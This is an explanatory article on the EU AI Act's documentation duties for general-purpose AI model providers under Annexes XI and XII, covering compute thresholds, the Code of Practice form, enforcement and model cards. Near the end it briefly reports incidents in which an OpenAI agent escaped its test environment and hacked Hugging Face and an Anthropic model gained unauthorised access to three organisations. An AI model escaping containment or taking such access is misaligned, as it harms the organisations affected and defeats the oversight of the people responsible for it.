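# EU AI Act Annexes XI and XII: the technical documentation duties of general-purpose AI model providers

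## Which models must be documented, by whom and since when

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. Chapter V concerns the models inside those products. Article 53(1), in that chapter, gives the providers of general-purpose AI models four duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page reproduces from the consolidated law of 27 July 2026:

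- Keep an up-to-date technical file on the model, with at least the items in Annex XI, and supply it on request to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these providers) and, through it, to national competent authorities (the member states' AI regulators).
- Give downstream providers, the companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems, enough information to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own legal obligations. Annex XII lists the minimum.
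- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rightsholders' opt-outs.
- Publish a summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

The main subjects here are the technical documentation and the information for downstream providers. The copyright policy and the public training summary appear only where they relate to those two.

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by the risk of their use, but a model that can draft contracts, write code and answer medical questions has no single use. Legislators added rules for these models after generative AI spread rapidly, as the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* recounts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*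 (2025, the "Commission guidelines") explain that documentation is needed because a company that builds on someone else's model has to understand that model, both to make its product work and to comply with the Act.

### What counts as a general-purpose AI model

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition applies regardless of how the company releases the model, but it excludes models still in research, development or prototyping before any release.

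That definition has no numerical threshold, and a company cannot easily measure its model against "significant generality". The Commission guidelines therefore give an indicative two-part test. The model's training compute, the total computation used to train it, must exceed 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), and the model must be able to generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text.

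The Commission chose compute because it saw no feasible way to list the abilities a model must have and wanted a test that smaller companies could apply without much effort. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of a model's parameters (the values it learns in training) multiplied by the number of training examples, so it reflects both model size and the amount of data. A recital of the Act mentions models with at least a billion parameters, and 10^23 FLOP is about what developers typically use to train a model of that size on a large dataset. The output requirement rests on the view that generating language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason to a greater degree than any other kind of output does.

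The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy, and its examples show where the test gives the wrong answer. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP on a broad range of text from the internet is very likely a general-purpose AI model. A model trained with the same compute only to transcribe speech is not, even though it generates text and is well over the compute threshold, because transcription is all it can do competently. Image upscalers and text-to-speech models are excluded for the same reason. Chess and weather models are excluded because they do not meet the output requirement.

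A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still a general-purpose AI model if it can handle a wide range of tasks, and its provider must document it. The most likely candidates are probably small models distilled from a larger one (trained to imitate its outputs), because the Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model.

The 10^23 figure is in the guidelines, not the Act, so the Commission can change it without legislation. It already changed the figure once, between the public consultation and the final text. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that ignores the figure is relying on winning in court later.

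### The higher threshold for systemic risk

A second figure, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself. Under Article 51(2), a model above this threshold is presumed to match the capabilities of the most advanced models and therefore counts as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the whole Act, shows the same figure after this year's amendments. The Commission can adjust the threshold only through a delegated act, a formal legal instrument.

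A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. At the same time, the provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model poses no systemic risk, but the duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The provider of a model classified this way must keep a longer technical file and cannot use the open-source exemption. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

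### Who is the provider

The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark, whether for money or for free. A company that commissions a model from another company and releases it is therefore the provider. A developer that uploads its model to a repository hosted by someone else is still the provider. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator.

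"Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission interprets this broadly to include offering the model through an API, a download, a cloud service, a website chatbot or a mobile app. A model that a company uses only for internal processes can also qualify if those processes are essential to a product or service for others, or affect the rights of people in the EU.

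A provider outside the EU has the same duties as one inside it and must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU. If a developer supplies its model only outside the EU and a customer then builds it into a product sold in the EU, the Commission treats the developer as the model's provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU. If the developer has done so, for example in the licence, the customer becomes the provider and must document the model, despite not having trained it.

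### Updates and modifications

Under the Commission guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities. If the same provider later fine-tunes the model, compresses it or merges it with other versions, the result still counts as the same model. The provider must have technical documentation and information for downstream providers for each model on the market, and must keep both up to date throughout the model's lifecycle. A new version does not by itself require a new set of documents, but the provider may have to update the existing ones.

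If someone other than the original provider modifies a model, the Commission considers them a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is again compute, and the modification must use more than one third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because training a large model on the same additional data takes more compute than training a small one.

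If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original model took, the European Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. These substitutes can be much stricter than the normal rule. For example, if the original used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a modifier who knows this can use up to 10^24 FLOP before becoming a provider, while one who neither knows nor can estimate it can use only about a thirtieth as much. Providers that don't disclose their compute can therefore burden those who modify their models, though perhaps not often, because few modifications are anywhere near this size. In its questions and answers on the guidelines, the European Commission expects that most fine-tuning will not trigger the duties.

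A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the change, including any new sources of training data, and can add this to the existing file. The copyright policy and the public training summary also need to cover only the data used in the modification. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified model counts as one too, and the modifier takes on all the extra duties. It is not always clear who modified a model, for instance when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's interface. The Commission looks at the facts of each case, and control over the model's weights (its learned parameters) may be an important factor.

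### The timetable, and what changed in 2026

The current dates, from the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, are these:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
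| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products |

The documentation duties applied even during the year without enforcement. A provider that released a new model in October 2025, for example, owed both sets of documentation from the start, although the Commission could not yet fine it for lacking them.

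The Commission guidelines apply the August 2027 deadline to models that were on the market before August 2025, and they count all later training by the same provider as part of a model's life. On this reading, a provider has until August 2027 to document even a version released in 2026, if that version is built on the same pre-training run as one of those older models. Outsiders often cannot tell which releases share a pre-training run, so they cannot easily tell which providers are already late.

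The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to the last two dates in the table, but postponed nothing for general-purpose models. The consolidated text of Article 53 shows no amendment, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, an online copy of the amended transitional rules, still has the August 2027 deadline for older models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), a law firm's summary, reaches the same conclusion.

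The postponement leaves model providers' duty to supply the Annex XII information in force since August 2025, but it delays when some downstream providers urgently need that information. Part of its purpose is to help them meet their own obligations, and many of the heaviest, those for high-risk systems, now begin only in December 2027 or later. For downstream providers whose systems are on the Act's list of sensitive uses, the urgent need has moved from August 2026 to December 2027.

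The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive oversight of AI systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model will therefore usually have one supervisor for both.

### The Code of Practice and who has signed it

The annexes list what a provider must document but do not specify how it should prove that it has done so. Article 53(4) allows providers to rely on a code of practice. The current code is on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Transparency Chapter covers the two documentation duties and contains the Model Documentation Form, which turns the annexes into fields to fill in. Separate chapters cover copyright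 and systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Authorities presume that a provider complies if it follows a European harmonised standard, which is a technical specification from the EU's standards bodies. The Code gives no such presumption of conformity, as the recitals of the Omnibus regulation state. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, so the Commission can no longer use that route to extend the Code to companies that refused it.

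Signatories get easier treatment. The European Commission will focus on checking whether they follow the Code, and may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A provider that has not signed must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the provider's measures with those in the Code one by one. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

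Most of the large Western developers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Kroet (2025), reporting for Euronews, counted 26 companies on the first list on 1 August 2025. In September 2026 the European Commission's list had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission separately listed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which signed only the Safety and Security Chapter and must therefore prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

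Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had already named the last three, which are among the main Chinese developers, as non-signatories early in 2026. Article 53 still requires all four to keep the same technical documentation and give downstream providers the same information as signatories must, unless the open-source exemption covers a particular model. Meta has signed a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, which the European Commission lists under a confusingly similar "transparency" title, but this has no bearing on the documentation of Meta's models.

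## What the two annexes require, item by item

Annex XI lists the information that providers must document for the authorities, and Annex XII lists the information for downstream providers. Most items in the two lists are short phrases such as "the architecture and number of parameters", with no unit, level of precision or method of measurement. The Code of Practice's Model Documentation Form supplies those details.

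### Annex XI, Section 1: the file for every model

The file must suit "the size and risk profile of the model", so the provider of a small model can write less. *Annex XI* begins with a general description:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform, and the kinds of AI system that can include it
- the acceptable use policy
- the release date and methods of distribution
- the architecture and number of parameters
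- the type (such as text or images) and format of inputs and outputs
- the licence

A more detailed description follows, mostly about how the provider built the model:

- the technical means, such as instructions and tools, that a company needs to build the model into a system
- the design of the model and its training, including the key choices, the reasons for them and what the model is optimised for
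- the data used for training, testing and validation: its type, origin, amount and main characteristics, how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned it, and how the provider looked for unsuitable sources and biases
- the computational resources and time used for training
- the known or estimated energy consumption of the model

Section 1 requires no information about how well the model performs, so the provider of a model without systemic risk can complete this file without any evaluation results.

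### Annex XI, Section 2: additions for systemic risk

Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe their evaluations in detail, including the results, criteria, metrics, and method for identifying the model's limitations. Where applicable, they must describe their adversarial testing, such as red teaming, in which testers try to trigger unwanted behavior. The same item covers adaptations of the model, including alignment and fine-tuning. The last item requires providers to describe the system architecture, where applicable, by explaining how the software components build on or feed into each other.

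The Model Documentation Form does not cover Section 2. Signatories document those items under Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security Chapter, according to the Transparency Chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani). xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so it can still rely on the Code for Section 2.

### Annex XII: the list for downstream providers

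*Annex XII* repeats Annex XI's general description of the model almost word for word. It also requires details of how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, the relevant software versions, and the maximum size of inputs and outputs. For training data, it requires only the type, provenance and curation methods. It omits the reasons for design choices, the amount of data, and the compute and energy used.

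Annex XII has no item on evaluations or known weaknesses. Yet Article 53(1)(b) requires model providers to give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A model provider that supplies only the listed items could therefore breach the article.

### What the form adds

In the *Model Documentation Form*, crosses mark each field's intended recipients. Many fields have a recommended length, and these add up to only about 3,000 words. Signatories can use another format if it contains the same information. They must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market.

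The main items and recipients are these ("s.f." means significant figures, and is a minimum):

| Item | AI Office | National competent authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 2 s.f. | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Architecture | General description | General description | General description |
| Maximum input size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
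| Training process and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types and sources of data | Tick boxes | Tick boxes | Tick boxes |
| Data cleaning and filtering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | 2 s.f. | 1 s.f. | No |
| Training time | Days and hardware-days, 1 s.f. | One of four ranges | No |
| Training compute | 2 s.f. | Order of magnitude | No |
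| Training energy | 2 s.f. | 2 s.f. | No |
| Computation for a benchmark task in use | 2 s.f. | 2 s.f. | No |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |

The AI Office can receive the most precise figures, while downstream providers get hardly any. National competent authorities are in between, perhaps because they mainly request a file to check a high-risk AI system that another company built on the model. Such a check rarely requires a compute figure with more than one significant digit.

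The parameter ranges are wide. One runs from 500 million to 5 billion, and another from 100 billion to 500 billion. For the largest models, a downstream provider learns only that the model has more than a trillion parameters.

### How providers estimate training compute

Providers may choose how to estimate compute, but they must describe their method in the form. The Commission guidelines set out two methods, mainly to help companies check whether a model crosses a compute threshold, but the same estimate can go into the form.

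The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak the chips achieved. If the number of chips changed during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

The architecture-based method counts operations from the design of the model. For large, dense language models built on the transformer, the standard architecture, it reduces to a simple approximation:

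C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, counted again each time the model trains on them. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter and token when the model makes a prediction, and four more when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. "Dense" means that every parameter helps process every token. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, so using their total parameter count as P would overstate the compute.

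The European Commission accepts an estimate of training compute if the provider honestly believes the true figure is within 30% of it. Providers should document their assumptions and the uncertainty. All operations count equally towards the total, whatever their numerical precision.

Which compute a provider counts depends on the purpose. For an ordinary general-purpose AI model, training compute includes only what directly contributes to updating the parameters. To test whether a model has systemic risk, the provider must count cumulative compute, which in general means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including any the provider discards. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. If it merges several models, it adds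 together the compute used for each.

The cumulative total can exclude evaluations, red teaming, failed experiments whose results the company discarded, and auxiliary models such as reward models that score answers during training. It also excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, since a developer may not be able to tell it from other public data.

The form's compute field does not specify which of the two definitions applies, so two providers could report different totals for the same work. The AI Office would have to read their method descriptions to notice the difference.

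### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a dense language model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The architecture-based formula gives:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

This is above the indicative threshold for a general-purpose AI model and below the one for systemic risk, so the company must document the items in Section 1 of Annex XI but normally not those in Section 2.

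The company used 2,048 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP (989 × 10^12 FLOP) per second, the figure in the guidelines' H100 example. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, the run took about 53,000 chip-days, or 26 days. If each chip drew 700 watts, and cooling and other facility needs added 20%, training used about 1,100 megawatt-hours (MWh). The real figure would be somewhat higher, because this estimate leaves out the servers' other components. At 50% of peak speed, which the guidelines assume in their examples, the estimate would fall to about 850 MWh.

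The recipients would see the following:

- **AI Office:** 3.0 × 10^10 parameters, 1.0 × 10^13 tokens, 26 days of training, 5.3 × 10^4 H100-days, 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and 1.1 × 10^3 MWh.
- **National competent authorities:** 15 to 50 billion parameters, 1 × 10^13 tokens, less than one month of training, 10^24 FLOP and 1.1 × 10^3 MWh.
- **Downstream providers:** 15 to 50 billion parameters, and nothing on the other quantities.

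Rounding the compute figure for national competent authorities conceals less than it seems to, because they also receive the energy figure to two significant figures, and an official who knows the type of chip can estimate compute from it. Assuming the same power and overhead, and utilisation of 30% to 50%, 1,100 MWh corresponds to 1.4 to 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That range is about as precise as the 30% margin that the guidelines allow the company. A downstream provider cannot do this calculation because it has neither the energy figure nor the number of tokens.

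### Energy

Annex XI requires providers to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". If the consumption is unknown, the provider may estimate it from the computational resources used. The form treats training and inference (running the finished model) separately.

The provider enters the energy used for training in MWh, either measured or estimated. If it cannot estimate this figure because a compute or hardware supplier has withheld critical information, it may enter "N/A" but should disclose what type of information is missing.

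For inference, the provider chooses a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and reports the number of operations it takes rather than an energy figure. According to a footnote, energy use in operation depends on more than the model itself, so the form covers only the part that depends on the model alone.

The reason has some merit, because the same model can run on efficient or inefficient hardware, and the provider of an openly released model does not control where others run it. But the operation count is a poor guide to energy use. The invented model would need about 6 × 10^15 FLOP to generate 100,000 tokens. On one H100 with the same power draw and overhead, that would use about 3.5 watt-hours at 40% utilisation and 28 watt-hours at 5%. The authorities also cannot work out the model's total consumption from the count, because it does not show how often people use the model. Even the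 operation counts may not be comparable, since each provider chooses its own task.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained about the "N/A" option to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. He argued that this exemption violates the Act's binding text and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Green Software Foundation calls the exemption a loophole.

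They are right that Annex XI contains no such exemption. But the exemption should rarely apply in practice, because the form also requires the provider to give the AI Office its hardware-days, and multiplying those by the chip's rated power gives a rough estimate of energy use. "N/A" seems defensible mainly when the supplier does not disclose how much power its chips use, which might happen with a cloud company's own designs. Providers do not have to publish their completed forms, so outsiders cannot tell how often they answer "N/A".

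The Commission told Lagodinsky that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. Lagodinsky had also suggested that the Commission approve the Code through an implementing act, but the Digital Omnibus has since removed its power to do so. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who cannot compel the Commission to act, opened an inquiry in February 2026. She closed it in October by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data, as the title of the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) indicates.

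### No official method of measurement yet

The Commission could settle many of these questions. Article 53(5) allows it to adopt delegated acts specifying how to measure and calculate the items in Annex XI, especially compute and energy, so that the results are comparable and verifiable. Article 53(6) allows it to amend both annexes as technology develops. By early December 2026 it had not used either power.

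AI Office officials said at a public event in November 2024 that an act on energy might follow once a method existed, Kroet reported. But in February 2026 an internal Commission note listed energy reporting among the "de-prioritised" measures, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note put procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models first, and the Commission has since adopted an implementing regulation on model evaluations and fining proceedings.

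The Commission is still working on a method for measuring energy use in training and inference, and consulted on it in April and May 2026. The consultation was part of a study meant to contribute to a measurement framework and to the design of a possible energy and emissions label, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* points out that the Act gives no legal basis for such a label.

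There is also no harmonised standard for documenting general-purpose models or measuring their energy use. Article 40(2) requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies for deliverables on the energy-efficient development of these models. However, the two bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, are working mainly on standards for high-risk AI systems. That work is late, and in October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed it up (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Until there is an official method, each provider uses its own, and the AI Office must allow for the differences when it compares files.

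### Where the form requires less than the annexes

The clearest gap concerns model size. Annex XII requires providers to tell downstream providers the "number of parameters", and a range such as 15 to 50 billion is not a number. There are smaller gaps too:

- Annex XI calls for a "detailed description" of the training process, whereas the form's field is for a "general description" with a recommended length of 400 words.
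- Both annexes require the tasks that the model is intended to perform. In the form, a provider can instead list the uses it restricts or prohibits, or enter "N/A" if either list would be incompatible with the model's licence.
- Annex XI includes the technical means of integration in the authorities' file, but the form marks that field only for downstream providers. This probably matters little, because the AI Office can request additional information.

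In other places the form covers more than the annexes require. For example, it has fields for evidence of the model's authenticity and for any earlier models the provider built on.

The main argument for the parameter range is trade secrecy. Article 53(1)(b) makes the duty to inform downstream providers subject to the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. An exact parameter count helps rivals estimate what a model cost to train and costs to run, and some downstream providers are rivals. Most downstream providers also lose little by not being given the exact count. A company that downloads the weights can count the parameters itself, and one that uses the model through an API seldom needs the number. An API user that does need it can ask for more information under the Code, again subject to the protection of trade secrets.

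The trade secrecy argument for disclosing only a range is weaker for national competent authorities, which also receive only the range. They are bound by the confidentiality rules of Article 78, and the trade secret protection in Article 53(1)(b) concerns only downstream providers. Even for downstream providers, trade secrecy may justify withholding a particular number that is secret, but it does not obviously justify a range for every model. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, so it will probably not act against a signatory that discloses only the range. The Court of Justice could still decide that "number of parameters" means the exact number.

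## Who receives the documentation, and how it compares with a model card

Downstream providers should get their part of the documentation without asking, while the authorities get theirs only on request. The public has no right to any of it.

### Delivery to downstream providers

Signatories of the Code must make the fields marked for downstream providers available without waiting to be asked. They must also publish contact details, normally on their website, so that companies can ask for more. A downstream provider is entitled to additional information if it needs it to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations, or to comply with the Act. The Transparency Chapter by Oliver and Bommasani requires signatories to answer within a reasonable time, and within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional. Signatories can still withhold trade secrets.

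The right to ask for more information matters because Annex XII does not list evaluations. A company building a recruitment tool, for example, could ask how well the model handles CVs in Polish, which no field in the form covers. The 14-day limit for answering is in the Code, not the Act, so a provider that has not signed the Code has no fixed deadline.

Article 53(1)(b) covers companies that "intend to integrate" the model as well as existing customers. If anyone can buy access to a model through an API, almost any software company could plausibly say that it intends to integrate it. It is then probably easiest for the provider to publish the Annex XII information on its public developer pages.

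### Requests from the authorities

Each provider keeps its own documentation and supplies items only when the AI Office requests them. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only what is strictly necessary for the specific task.

Under Article 75(3), a national competent authority must first make all appropriate efforts to get the information itself. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. National authorities will probably make little use of this route before December 2027, because it is mainly for checking high-risk AI systems and the first duties for those systems begin then. Many authorities may also not be ready to use it. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance, which was due in August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*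 (高, 2026).

### Confidentiality and retention

Article 78 requires recipients to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and to keep it secure. According to Oliver and Bommasani, this applies to everyone who receives information from the form, so a downstream provider cannot simply publish confidential details it receives. Authorities must also delete the data once they no longer need it.

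The provider, by contrast, has to keep old versions of the documentation. The Code's ten-year period runs from the date the model reaches the market, not from the date of each version. For a model released in October 2025, the provider must keep every version until October 2035, including one it replaced in 2034. Article 54 of the Act similarly requires the authorised representative of a provider outside the EU to keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years.

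Old versions of the documentation let the AI Office check what a provider had written down at a given time. For instance, if a model causes harm in 2029, investigators can see whether the provider knew in 2026 about a relevant gap in its training data.

### Enforcement powers

The Commission's powers over model providers come from four articles of the Act:

- **Article 91:** it can request documents and information.
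- **Article 92:** it can evaluate a model, through an API or other technical means, if the information it has is insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk.
- **Article 93:** it can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Article 101:** it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

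The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. For a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum is still €15 million, although fines must be proportionate.

A provider can be fined for missing documentation and for how it responds to a request. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers are infringements in themselves, as is a refusal to answer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). This gives the documentation duties much of their force, because a provider that invents a compute figure for its file risks a fine if it supplies that figure when the AI Office asks.

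Downstream providers can complain to the AI Office if they believe a model provider has broken the rules. The AI Office has opened a channel for these complaints and promises confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Downstream providers are the most likely to notice that Annex XII information is missing, but they depend on the model provider for a vital part of their product, so some will hesitate to complain even in confidence. Employees can use a separate whistleblower tool.

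The AI Office has few staff for this work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people in late July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A few days later, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the AI Office as a whole was adding 38 people. The office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. Even so, it is unlikely to read every provider's file, let alone check the figures.

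### The first information requests

Before August 2026, the AI Office could inspect a model only if the developer agreed. It also held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access while Anthropic was still under pressure to grant access to Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson responded that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began.

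The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, also said the requests were sent that week in an interview Euractiv published on 26 August, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

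A Commission spokesman told Borak (2026) that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received an information request (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission did not name the companies. *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but only as "reportedly" among the recipients.

The questions varied. The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright law, and Virkkunen said that it had contacted developers who had not published a training summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain:

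- how they protect their models from theft, by people or by AI
- how much access they give to external evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

Virkkunen said that not every provider received the safety questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

None of these accounts mentions a request for the Annex XI file itself. The requests are not public, so some may have covered parts of it. Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office expects providers to have their documentation ready. But the Commission's stated priorities were security and copyright, and it seems to have left compute, energy and design choices for later.

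According to Euractiv, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a first request only if the provider also fails to answer a second.

That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The two companies volunteered documents that the AI Office considered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In October the Commission went back to the companies and asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

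It is unclear whether the Act covers such incidents, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. If the model in an incident was still in development and not yet on the market, its provider may not have owed anyone technical documentation on it.

By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fines under these powers. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also called on the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, such as compute use and evaluation results.

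### How model cards differ

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted every released model to come with a short public document in nine sections:

1. Model details, such as the developer, version and licence
2. Intended use
3. Factors that may affect performance, such as demographic group or lighting
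4. Metrics
5. Evaluation data
6. Training data
7. Quantitative analyses
8. Ethical considerations
9. Caveats and recommendations

The quantitative analyses were the most important part of the model card proposal. A face-recognition model with high average accuracy can still fail often on darker-skinned women, and a single score does not show this. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted model cards to report results for each group separately and for combinations of groups.

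Their format suited models with one task, such as detecting smiles in photographs. For a general-purpose AI model, nobody can list all the uses or all the groups that matter for each. The annexes deal with this partly by leaving performance out:

| | Model card (2019) | Annex XI | Annex XII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Anyone | AI Office and, through it, national competent authorities | Downstream providers |
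| Legal force | Voluntary | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Performance | By group | Only for models with systemic risk | Not listed |
| Ethical considerations | Yes | Only checks for bias in the data | No |
| Reasons for design choices | No | Yes | No |
| Compute and energy | No | Yes | No |
| Checking | Readers who can use the model can test it | The AI Office can demand evidence, evaluate the model and impose fines | Downstream providers can test the model and complain |

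A model card therefore cannot replace either set of documents, although a provider can reuse the card's text. Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *TechOps* about the Act's documentation rules for AI systems. Recital 89 recommends model cards only to developers of free and open-source tools and components "other than general-purpose AI models".

Mamirov and colleagues scored 100 model cards against Annex IV of the Act, which lists the documentation for high-risk AI systems. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reports that the cards usually included technical details but largely lacked information on safety and interpretability. Because the scores are based on Annex IV, they do not show how many of the cards would satisfy Annex XI or XII.

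### A system card beside Annex XI

Leading laboratories now publish system cards, which are much longer than the cards of 2019 and mostly about safety. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, three months after the documentation duties began. It covers the main items of Annex XI as follows:

| Annex XI item | In the system card? |
|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | No |
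| Types and sources of data | Broad categories, such as public web pages and data from users who opted in |
| Amount of data | No |
| Data cleaning | Names methods such as deduplication, with little detail |
| Training process | General description |
| Training compute and time | No |
| Energy consumption | No |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | Yes, at length |

The card is most useful for Section 2 of Annex XI, on evaluations, and least useful for Section 1, on how the provider built the model. Mamirov and colleagues found roughly the reverse, with technical details common and safety information rare. Frontier laboratories have commercial reasons to keep technical details secret and face public pressure to show that their models are safe.

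Outsiders have to estimate what the cards omit, and their estimates can stay wrong for a long time. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) disclosed that public estimates of its models' training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anyone who relied on the higher estimates would have attributed too much progress to computing power and too little to better algorithms. They might also have overestimated how far limits on chips would hold back a competitor. The AI Office could have requested the compute figure for each model, to two significant figures, but the public still has only an upper limit for most of them.

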